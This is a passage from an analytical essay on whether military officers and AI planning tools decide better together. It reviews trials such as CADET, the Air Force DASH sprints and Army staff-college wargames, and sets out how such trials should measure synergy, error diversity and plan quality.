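The officer gives 30 vehicles a 90 per cent chance of being launchers, and 27 of them are. The officer gives another five a 40 per cent chance, and two of them are. The officer and the machine are both well calibrated, and each alone gets 30 of the 35 vehicles right. A staff that follows the more confident partner or averages the two probabilities gets only 27 right, because the more confident partner is wrong whenever the two disagree. The staff could discover this only from a record of how both had done on the same cases.

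Peng and colleagues allow one exception. One partner can safely decide by default, with the other overruling it only when certain, provided the second partner is never wrong when certain. An officer who has just spoken to the pilot of a friendly jet comes close to that standard. The crewman on Vincennes who announced an F-14 may have felt just as sure, but the aircraft was an airliner.

A benefit from teaming is also hard to guarantee when the machine's quality is uncertain. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing exactly how accurate it is. In their model, the person is sure to benefit if the AI's estimates have at least some known minimum relation to the truth and its errors do not run in the same direction as the person's. If the errors tend to coincide, the person can be sure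 of a gain only if the AI is good enough, or the person's judgement poor enough, to make up for it. On real forecasting and social science questions, the errors of people and language models tended to coincide. Telling the models to look for factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

### A tested machine's record

One objection is that an army can learn beforehand which partner is better. It can test a classifier on 10,000 labelled images before deploying it, and every copy will behave the same way. If the machine scored 95 per cent and the officers 80, the commander already knows that the machine is better, and would lose accuracy by using a team that does worse than the machine.

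Research on human judges partly supports this. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* notes that people find it hard to recognise the real experts in a group, and Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, report that averaging two estimates usually beats trying to choose the better one. Averaging both makes sense when nobody has tracked how accurate each person is. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that when researchers could rank economic forecasters by their past results, averaging only the top ones worked best. An army with good test results for its machine is closer to this second case, at least for recognising vehicles.

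The usual reply is that an AI will face different conditions in war than in testing. Developers commonly set aside some of their data at random for testing, so the test cases resemble the training cases more closely than the enemy's vehicles will. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by having participants use an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend or to guess people's professions from short biographies. Some cases resembled the AI's training data, and others were chosen to differ from it, such as younger defendants for an AI trained on older ones. On familiar cases, the teams tended to do worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and the teams sometimes did slightly better than the AI at predicting reoffending.

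This supports the reply only weakly, because the teams mostly narrowed the gap without closing it. New conditions, such as decoys or lack of sleep, can spoil an officer's judgement too. An army can also test the software in more conditions. The Pentagon's figures for Maven show accuracy falling by half or more in bad weather, so a commander can use the forecast to judge when to trust the software less. It is much harder to test against an enemy who studies the software and then changes how vehicles look or move. The software's past record may then mislead commanders most when they have come to rely on it.

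## Experiments with military planners

Few experiments on human-machine teams have used military planners, and those that did were mostly designed to find out how much time the software saved. A trial must score people with and without the machine to show augmentation, and must also score the machine alone to show synergy.

### CADET, an early planning aid

More than twenty years ago, the planning aid CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) could do much of the detailed work of an army staff. The commander supplied the idea as a sketch and a short statement with up to 20 main tasks, such as seizing a hill before attacking a tank company. CADET broke these into as many as 500 smaller actions and assigned them units, routes and times. It also applied expert rules about how the enemy might react. For example, enemy guns might shell a unit passing through another's lines, so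 CADET planned for friendly guns to be ready to fire back. The calculation took about 20 seconds on a laptop. If a plan exceeded a limit, such as the supplies available, CADET finished it anyway and highlighted the problem for an officer to resolve.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* describes a blind test in which CADET's developers compared its plans with human ones. They took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the plans that human staffs had written by hand. CADET generated plans from the same sketches, and a retired officer then changed or deleted 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. Nine senior officers graded four plans each from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality, without knowing who or what had produced them.

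CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. The grades varied so much that a test of this size could easily have missed a real difference of one point. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, not counting the time spent entering the sketch, while a human plan took about 16. The 16 is an estimate because nobody had recorded how long the staffs worked.

The judges may have cared more about tidiness than about authorship. The developers gave them some of the human plans as written and others with the spelling corrected and the terms standardised. The untidied plans scored an average of 3.9, and the published averages imply about 5 for the tidied ones. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, any headquarters that uses language models risks overrating the models' drafts, which are always tidy.

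The Fort Leavenworth trial mentioned earlier was closer to real staff work. Both teams, whose officers had 11 to 23 years of service, went through a full brigade planning cycle. The team using CADET finished much faster than the team planning by hand, and their plans were of comparable quality.

CADET's users had some trouble understanding its output, even though it used the Army's familiar grid, with time along the top and functions such as artillery and supply down the side. The developers suspect that such a grid helps people record their own reasoning but does not explain someone else's well. Users could also watch CADET build a plan a few tasks at a time, but they usually stopped watching once they trusted it. Officers who have not followed how a plan was built are less able to notice its errors.

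Neither trial scored CADET without human help, so they could test only for augmentation. In both trials, a staff with CADET produced plans only as good as those made without it, but needed much less time.

### The first two Air Force sprints

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one kind of decision and military crews try them. The Air Force divides battle management, the work of directing forces during an operation, into 13 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop.

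The first sprint, in April 2025, was about deciding which battlefield actions, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the crews decided seven times faster with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors at about the same rate.

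Everyone used the tools second, so practice may explain some of the extra speed. GIDE 9, an earlier Pentagon experiment with logistics software, avoided this problem by giving the AI to one team of staff officers while another worked without it (Breaking Defense).

The results also mix two comparisons. The seven-fold gain in speed is for people working with the software, but the figures for valid solutions and errors describe the software's own output. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team, said that the software had responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* instead reported that people could handle twice as many problems with the software's help. The sprint is evidence that the tools augment crews' speed, but the Air Force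 did not publish how often crews using them were right.

During DASH 2 in July 2025, six companies and one military team wrote software that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the sprints, said that human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed.

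Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: the software had chosen a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements could be true, since the people may have made just as many mistakes.

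The 400-fold figure covers only the writing of plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human crew needed to write its three. But the officer can stop at the first valid plan, which would take about three minutes on average if 70 per cent of the plans are valid.

This works only if the officer recognises invalid plans. An infrared weapon looks sensible until someone compares its limits with the weather report. An officer who misses half of the invalid plans, and never rejects a valid one, would end up with an invalid plan about 18 per cent of the time.

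The official account also mentions that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This suggests that people and software make different kinds of errors. A program that ignores cloud makes the same mistake whenever cloud matters, so its developers can fix all those cases together, whereas no single correction can remove the scattered mistakes of a tired crew.

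DASH 2 tested crews with and without the software, but the published figures compare unaided people with the software's own output, so they cannot show augmentation or synergy.

### The best tool against the crews

In the third sprint, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan sequences of actions, such as an airstrike with its refuelling and jamming, or the protection of a drifting naval vessel. People took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

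Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the Air Force team, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately stressed the crews and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of the weapons data they knew from work. The people and the software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people tended to forget it under pressure.

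The makers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. Some of the 97 per cent therefore reflects human work done before timing began. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

Singling out the best tool also makes the software look better than it was. If all six companies' tools had a true rate of 85 per cent valid plans, and the organisers scored 20 plans from each, the best of the six would score about 94 per cent on average through luck alone. Luck of this kind could not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would have been fairer.

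Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant output. However, the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The sprint may therefore not have tested the kind of mistake Claude described in DASH 2.

The crews did work with the tools, and one American lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the Air Force published no score for the plans that crews produced with the software's help, so DASH 3 can't show augmentation or synergy either. If the 97 per cent held up in other conditions, only three plans in 100 would be invalid, so people could add little by removing them. They might still add something by choosing well among the valid plans, but the sprint did not score that skill. Ohlund also said that none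 of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that writing courses of action was only one of the 13 steps.

### Linked tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force tested three of these steps together in a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, the next chose a weapon or other capability, and a third added the supporting forces. In each run, the three tools came from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026)).

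Linking tools in this way compounds their errors. If each of the three is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right in 73 per cent of cases. A crew that checks the choice of weapon before the third tool starts can catch a mistake at that point, but a crew that sees only the finished plan has to work out where the mistake arose.

The linking program could also let a crew ask two differently built tools the same question, which would be an easy way to add a second judgement. In MASH, the companies' tools ran in sequence and did not check one another's output.

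The published results are limited. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes an Air Force captain who said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. The laboratory's lead for the sprint reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans during the second week. By then the developers had improved the tools and the crews had practised with them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the early trends resembled those of previous sprints, but that the analysis was still under way.

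A further sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The organisers again ran scenarios with and without the companies' tools, and software scored each run as it happened, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems, where crews have to weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. These problems resemble command decisions more than matching weapons to targets does, but they are harder to score, as were the crisis games that compared experts with language models.

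The Army tested a similar program, COA-GPT, in a large experiment at Fort Irwin. U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the program as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Like the eight seconds in DASH 2, that time covers producing a plan but excludes deciding whether to use it.

### Comparisons at the Army's staff college

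Instructors and students at the US Army Command and General Staff College have compared staffs with and without language models in two exercises. In the first, on 12 November 2025, 32 officers in two groups tested their plans for a naval and air campaign in the Pacific. They entered their side's moves, and a language model worked out the enemy's reaction and estimated losses, fuel and new positions. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. They also identified 40 per cent more risks and branches, which are alternative steps in case events go differently (Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026)).

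The nine turns are the total for both groups, so if they worked separately, each completed four or five. Several members of these groups also wrote the article, which does not describe how the college chose who would work by hand. Still, this is one of the few military exercises to compare people with a human-machine team on something other than speed. It suggests augmentation, but it can't show synergy because the model was not also tested alone.

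The people and the model also seem to have caught some of each other's mistakes. In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not noticed. The officers repeatedly corrected the model's estimates, for example when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. This fits the premise that people and machines err on different cases, but nobody counted how often the officers changed something that was already right.

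The second exercise covered mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. Fourteen students did it by hand in about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. Two others used several language-model agents, including one for intelligence, and finished in two hours, or four person-hours.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted briefing was 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. But 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human product, so an agent that noticed a task the 14 students had missed would have lost marks for it. Because the scale measures resemblance, it cannot show that a different way of thinking helped. The article describes the AI's mission statement as clearer than the students', but the scale could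 not record that improvement.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on operational planning, offers a better way to mark such work. Because two briefings can differ and both be sound, it lists the separate conclusions that good planning requires, with the evidence for each, and checks whether a briefing reaches them. Applied to both staffs, this method could show which conclusions only the students reached and which only the agents did.

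### What officers did with the machine's answers

A disagreement with a machine can be useful even when nobody knows which side is right. In another wargame at the staff college, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. A language model estimated that the friendly force would keep 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy 40 per cent. The staff thought this far too optimistic.

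When the staff asked the model for its reasoning, they found that it had counted the full effect of aircraft and artillery, while they had assumed without noticing that this support would achieve little. They ran the turn again with weaker support, and friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 per cent. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that this proved the model's logic sound, but the result showed only that the model applied its tables consistently, not that the tables are true of a real battle. The disagreement did reveal an assumption that the staff had never stated.

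The same staff found that detailed instructions made the model favour friendly forces, while a simpler prompt gave results that seemed more realistic. The simpler prompt may well have been an improvement, but a staff that keeps rewording its prompts until the results look right will tend to remove disagreements it could have learned from.

The opposite happened at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team in a planning game asked a language model for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked good, but half an hour into the game the players realised that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, think the team nearly lost the game because of this. The staff-college officers had drawn up their plan themselves and knew it well enough to question the model, while the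 War College team had started from the machine's plan. This difference may explain the contrasting results, but two anecdotes are not enough to establish that.

In an exercise two weeks earlier, Army strategists had drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the model. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models by design cannot reason beyond what they have already seen. One omission by a model from 2024 is too little to support that conclusion, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The omission is still a good example of an error that people and a machine shared, and it took a human facilitator to notice it.

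Officers may also ask the machine for help mainly when they are least able to judge the answer. The US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found from surveys and usage data that students used it most during mission analysis and when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when he had to plan supply. Within their own fields, students often found its answers redundant, and they often preferred to ask one another. Officers have more to learn from the model outside their specialty, but they are also less likely to notice its mistakes there.

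During a 2026 exercise at Fort Polk, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used an AI tool to draft orders but did not let it write courses of action, according to three of the brigade's captains writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. The planning officer would talk through the operation for 20 minutes, and the tool would turn the transcript into a draft order within half an hour. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage. The executive officer also had the AI generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

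The drafts contained wrong unit names, invented labels for places on the map and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The heads of the staff sections, who presumably each knew their own subject well, caught these errors. The number of errors they missed is unknown because the exercise had no answer key. In the West Point test, researchers knew what every aircraft was.

### Which comparisons the trials allow

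| Trial | Results published for | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| CADET, blind comparison | People; software with light human editing | Augmentation (found in time, not in quality) |
| CADET, Fort Leavenworth | People; team | Augmentation (found in time, not in quality) |
| DASH 1 | People; software; team for speed only | Augmentation in speed |
| DASH 2 | People; software | Neither |
| DASH 3 | People; best software | Neither |
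| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's account of speed | Neither |
| DASH, July 2026 | None | Neither |
| Staff college, November 2025 wargame | People; team | Augmentation (more turns and more risks found) |
| Staff college, mission analysis | 14 people; two people with AI | Augmentation in speed |
| Staff college, second wargame; War College; Marine college; Fort Polk | Team only | Neither |

None of these trials published scores for people, machine and team on the same measure of quality, so none can show synergy. DASH 3 came closest, since its organisers scored the crews and the software, but they did not score the plans that crews submitted after using the software. Even Scale AI, whose software the War College team used, writes that military trials of AI in wargames have produced "too little comparative evidence".

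### More options, or more varied ones?

Having ten courses of action instead of three helps only if the other seven add useful alternatives. American commanders normally ask for at least three that differ in the forces they use, where the main effort goes or how they use the terrain, but a program asked for ten can reach that number by changing only the start time.

In automated planning, *Polyscene* (2026) describes the task of finding diverse plans as choosing a set S of at most k plans, each with a cost of at most c, that maximizes λ(S), where λ scores the diversity of a set of plans. The cost limit matters because it is easy to make bad plans different from one another.

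Choosing λ is difficult because someone has to decide which features make two plans different. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) gives the example of a team of rovers collecting soil, rock and images, where two plans count as different if they use different numbers of rovers.

Suppose four features of the river crossing matter: where the main force crosses, whether it uses a ford or a bridge, whether there is a feint, and when it starts. The difference between two plans is the share of these features on which they differ, and λ is the average difference over all pairs of plans. A program offers ten versions of the southern bridge crossing, each starting at a different hour. The staff offer a northern ford crossing at two in the morning, a southern bridge crossing at five, and the same southern crossing with a feint in the north.

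| | Program's ten plans | Staff's three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, counting all four features | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Diversity, counting only the start time | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The staff's plans are much more varied than the program's when compared on all four features, but less varied when compared only on start time. Any claim that software offers more variety therefore depends on which differences are counted.

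The published accounts of DASH report how many options the tools produced and how many were valid, but not how much the options differed. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A program can produce 300 solutions without any new idea by combining 12 aircraft with five weapons and five bases.

Nearly identical plans can still be useful. Ohlund argues for generating many courses of action because they keep options open as the situation develops. If the enemy damages one airbase, the commander may need the same strike from another base. But if all 300 solutions rely on infrared weapons, cloud rules out all of them. To guard against surprises, a commander needs plans that depend on different assumptions, and three such plans may be more useful than 300 that share an assumption.

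The staff-college wargame also suggests that output can grow faster than variety. The groups with AI played several times as many turns as the others but found only 40 per cent more risks and branches. Many of the extra turns probably covered risks and branches they had already found. The article about the exercise equates the nine turns with 900 because the model repeated its calculations with different random numbers. Those repetitions show how much luck could affect a plan, but they don't add another plan. In a different exercise described in Small Wars Journal, summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages averaged 20 with a model's help, so the commander had more to read.

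Simulation could help commanders compare large numbers of plans. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes unfinished work at West Point on a tool that would let them explore courses of action during an operation. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) found that a computer could evaluate alternatives fast enough to help in some battles, but did not settle how best to group the results for the decision-maker. The grouping could matter as much as the plans, because an officer who sees 300 solutions sorted by airbase may think there is plenty of choice and miss that they all need a clear sky, which sorting by sensor type would make obvious.

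## How to measure diversity, gain and loss

A trial of whether officers and a machine decide better together needs four arms: officers alone, the machine alone, officers working with the machine, and a mechanical rule that combines judgements the officers and the machine made separately. All four arms must get the same problems, information and deadline.

### What each arm reveals

| Arm | What it reveals |
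|---|---|
| Human alone | Whether the team achieves augmentation |
| Machine alone | Whether the team achieves synergy, once the human's score is also known |
| Interacting team | What a headquarters would get in practice |
| Mechanical combination | Whether the separate judgements contained enough for a gain |

Comparing a team with a mechanical rule that combines the partners' separate judgements helps to explain disappointing results. If the rule beats both partners but the team does not, the two judgements differed usefully but people failed to exploit the difference. If the rule also fails to beat both partners, either their errors overlap too much or the rule is a bad one. A team that beats the rule has gained something from the interaction itself, for example because a question from the machine reminded an officer of a damaged bridge.

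The rule can be as simple as averaging two estimates or following the more confident partner. The organisers must choose it before the trial or tune it on other cases, because a rule tuned on the test cases will look better than it is.

"Human alone" should mean the staff with the tools it already has. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-ordering experiment in which even the people without a language model saw a conventional algorithm's recommendation. People who also had the language model averaged 0.534 on the performance score, against 0.484 for the better of the other two arms. Resampling the participants showed that this gain was unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. But the experiment used only three stock problems, and resampling participants cannot show whether the gain would appear on other problems.

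Organisers can compare people working alone with different people working with the machine, or have each person answer alone and then again after seeing the machine's advice. All seven medical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed came from studies of the second kind, which show how each person's answer changed after the advice. But people may defend an answer they have already given, and a second look at the case might improve their answers even without a machine. Organisers could measure the effect of a second look by having some officers reconsider after hearing another officer instead of the machine. This would also show whether consulting a machine is a better use of the time than consulting a colleague.

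### Two hundred decisions

Suppose an officer and a machine each judge whether 200 vehicles are missile launchers, in a test where the correct answers are known. Both are right in 136 cases, only the officer in 24, only the machine in 34 and neither in 6. The officer is therefore right in 160 cases (80 per cent) and the machine in 170 (85 per cent). At least one is right in 194, so the best possible combined accuracy is 97 per cent.

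Working together, they get 172 right, or 86 per cent. That is synergy, but only just. The share of the available gain that they realise is

(team − better partner) / (best possible − better partner) = (172 − 170) / (194 − 170) = 1/12

The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With the officer's 160 as the baseline, the same team has realised 12 of a possible 34, or 35 per cent, and a supplier would probably prefer to quote that figure.

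Two teams can also reach 172 in very different ways.

| Who was right alone | Cases | Team A right | Team B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 136 | 136 | 133 |
| Only the machine | 34 | 34 | 28 |
| Only the officer | 24 | 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 172 | 172 |

Team A follows the machine almost every time, and would gain most from learning when to overrule it. Team B overrules it more often and catches nine of its errors, but also rejects six of its correct answers. Team B also gets three cases wrong that the officer and the machine had both initially got right. This can happen if both correctly call a vehicle a truck, and the officer then changes the answer to a launcher. A trial that examines only disagreements between the officer and the machine would miss these three cases.

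Real teams also sometimes depart from an answer that both members gave. In a study of spinal X-rays that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors alone were right 79 per cent of the time, the AI alone 78 per cent and the two together 88 per cent. The final decision was wrong in 16 of the 177 cases that the doctor and the AI had both got right. The doctors more than made up for these errors on other cases, partly by correcting 10 of the 14 that both had got wrong.

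Campagner and colleagues prove a general condition for synergy. A team must gain more correct answers than it loses, compared both with the human alone and with the machine alone. Compared with the machine, Team B gains the nine cases in which it rightly sided with the officer and the two it got right when both were wrong. It loses the six in which it wrongly rejected the machine's answer and the three it got wrong when both were right, for a net gain of two. Compared with the officer, its net gain is twelve.

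The two rescued cases also show that a team could score above 97 per cent. That figure is the most it can score by choosing between its members' first answers, but a person and a machine that talk to each other may find an answer neither had. Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions that both the person and the language model would probably have got wrong alone. On these, the teams scored 4.6 percentage points higher than they would have by always deferring to the more accurate partner.

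### Diversity measures and how they mislead

Several measures of diversity come from the same four counts. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which exactly one partner is right, here 58 out of 200, or 29 per cent. The both-wrong rate is 3 per cent. If a is the number of cases both get right, b the number only the officer gets right, c the number only the machine gets right and d the number both get wrong, the error correlation is

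(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In the example, ad and bc are both 816, so the correlation is zero.

All three measures can mislead, as these invented pairs show.

| | Officer 80%, machine 85%, errors independent | Officer 80%, machine 99%, officer wrong whenever the machine is | Both 95%, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 29% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Both-wrong rate | 3% | 1% | 0.25% |
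| Error correlation | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Possible gain over the better partner | 12 points | 0 points | 4.75 points |

In the middle pair, the officer can't correct any of the machine's errors. Yet the two disagree twice as often as the pair on the right, and they are wrong at the same time less often than the pair on the left. Their correlation is low only because the officer makes so many more mistakes than the machine.

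Disagreement also does not measure who is right. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the example of three classifiers that decide by majority vote. Two are always right and one is always wrong, so the vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong, but the average disagreement between classifiers stays the same. After comparing ten measures of diversity, Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that the measures were much use for building better teams of classifiers.

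How far a model's errors overlap with people's mostly reflects how accurate each of them is, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore often subtract the agreement they would expect by chance, as Goel and colleagues did for language models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this corrected measure cannot be high when two partners differ widely in accuracy, and that it is always zero if exactly one of them never errs. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases. That is roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in a well-known set of image tests. A small trial therefore can't rank two models by how much their errors differ from officers'.

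The choice of officers also matters, because a machine that complements one officer may duplicate another's judgements. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, corrected agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across the 45 pairs of ten human observers.

Part of any correlation between forecast errors comes from chance in the outcome, which affects both forecasters. If an officer gives a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will move tonight, a machine gives 75 per cent and the enemy stays put, both are wrong in the same direction, however differently they reasoned. This may help to explain why Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and a language model on forecasting questions, but only 0.22 when predicting the results of survey experiments. Lower correlation does not in itself make a combined forecast more accurate. Prompting the model to be contrarian cut the 0.96 to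 0.50, but the average squared error of a cautious combination of the two forecasts fell only from 0.154 to 0.153.

The distance between plans depends on which features someone compares, as with the program's ten versions of the southern bridge crossing. Plans that look far apart may also fail for the same reason. It is more useful to list events that might wreck a plan, such as rain, a lost bridge or an early counterattack, and count those that at least one plan would survive. This method still depends on someone thinking of the right events.

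Any single measure can mislead, so the report of a trial with known answers should include the four counts, from which readers can calculate the other measures. Better still, it should include the team's result for each of the four groups, as in the table of Teams A and B.

### Grading plans without a right answer

River-crossing plans cannot be scored against an answer key, so officers have to grade them without knowing who wrote them. In the old test of the planning aid CADET, described in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, the developers assigned plans to judges at random and never gave a judge two plans for the same scenario. To disguise the plans' style, they tidied copies of the human plans and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of CADET's. These changes did not hide every difference. Some judges disliked the amount of detail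 in CADET's plans and assumed that staff officers had wasted their time on it.

The judges also gave the same plan markedly different grades, and the standard deviation of the grades was about 2 on the ten-point scale. With that spread, a trial needs about 64 independent grades in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of one point. The CADET test had 36 sets of grades in all.

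Breaking a plan into narrower questions should help graders agree, though they will still disagree on some. *MA-Bench* has 1,257 pass-or-fail items across ten scenarios, such as whether a briefing recognises the tension between two of its tasks. When four planners marked 190 answers to such items, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the standard formula, averaging the marks of four such graders would raise reliability to about 0.74, so a trial should have several people grade each plan. Even high agreement would not prove the graders right, since officers from the same college may share a mistaken idea of a good plan.

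*MA-Bench* also weights its items, adding up to nine points for a vital conclusion and deducting up to nine for a dangerous mistake. Suppose a briefing should contain ten conclusions worth five points each. One staff reaches nine but makes a nine-point mistake, and scores (45 − 9)/50, or 0.72. Another reaches only eight but makes no such mistake, and scores 0.80. A simple count of conclusions would have ranked the first staff higher. The weights depend on judgement, so the organisers should set them before anyone sees a plan.

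Briefings also need a length limit, because a language model can write 20 pages as easily as three and will satisfy some items by mentioning everything. *MA-Bench* caps briefings at 3,000 words. Without the cap, models' scores correlated much more strongly with length.

AI judges make grading cheap. In *WARBENCH* (2026), AI judges using a checklist from experts in military law matched the experts' verdicts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, but there were only 27 cases, so a single changed verdict moves a judge's score by almost four percentage points. *MA-Bench*'s AI judge agreed with the four planners about as well as they agreed with one another, but models wrote all the briefings in the benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that the judge would grade briefings written by people fairly. Until someone does, a trial that compares officers with machines should have officers grade at least a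 large sample of the work.

### Repeated wargames and luck

A wargame tests a plan against an opponent, but the result depends partly on the umpire. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much, using 378 actions from nine games. For each action, an umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach for the action to succeed. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did. When the same AI umpire ruled a second time, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed if it adjusted a number from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent changed if it chose the number freely.

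Totals can hide such changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings was based on only 15 rulings. Epstein measured how consistent the umpires were, not whether they were right. Organisers of a military trial can easily address this problem by using the same rulebook and the same dice for every arm, and by running the umpire twice to see how much the results change when the plans stay the same.

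Even with a perfect umpire, luck affects the result of a game. Suppose one plan succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If a staff plays each plan once, the better plan succeeds and the worse one fails 28 per cent of the time, the reverse happens 18 per cent of the time, and otherwise both get the same result. It would take about 356 games of each plan to tell reliably which is better. Officers cannot play that many overnight. A simulation can, but its results are useful only if it models battle well.

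When luck matters this much, judging how the staff reached its decision is fairer than judging the outcome. Graders who don't know the outcome can check whether the staff used the information it had, compared real alternatives and stated what would change its mind. Epstein cites wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argued that the reasons for players' decisions are a more valuable product of a game than the decisions themselves.

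Graders who judge the process by rewarding every step of the doctrinal procedure will mark down a staff that reasoned well in an unfamiliar way, even though a trial of cognitive diversity should detect such reasoning. Language models can also write persuasive reasons for poor choices. A plan may have no right answer, but it rests on many claims that are right or wrong. It therefore helps to ask each arm of the trial for checkable predictions, such as when the enemy reserve will move or how long the bridge will take to build.

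### Time, confidence, disasters and lasting skill

The clock should start when a problem arrives and stop when the commander decides. The measured time should include preparing the data, reading the output and checking it. The times for generating plans in the Air Force's DASH sprints did not include these steps. The organisers should score decisions at several deadlines, since one arm of the trial may lead after five minutes and another after thirty. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality are not equivalent in practice, so a trial should report them separately.

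A trial should also record how confident each partner was in each answer. To be useful, confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A machine that is right 66 per cent of the time and reports 66 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but an officer can't use its confidence to tell which answers to doubt.

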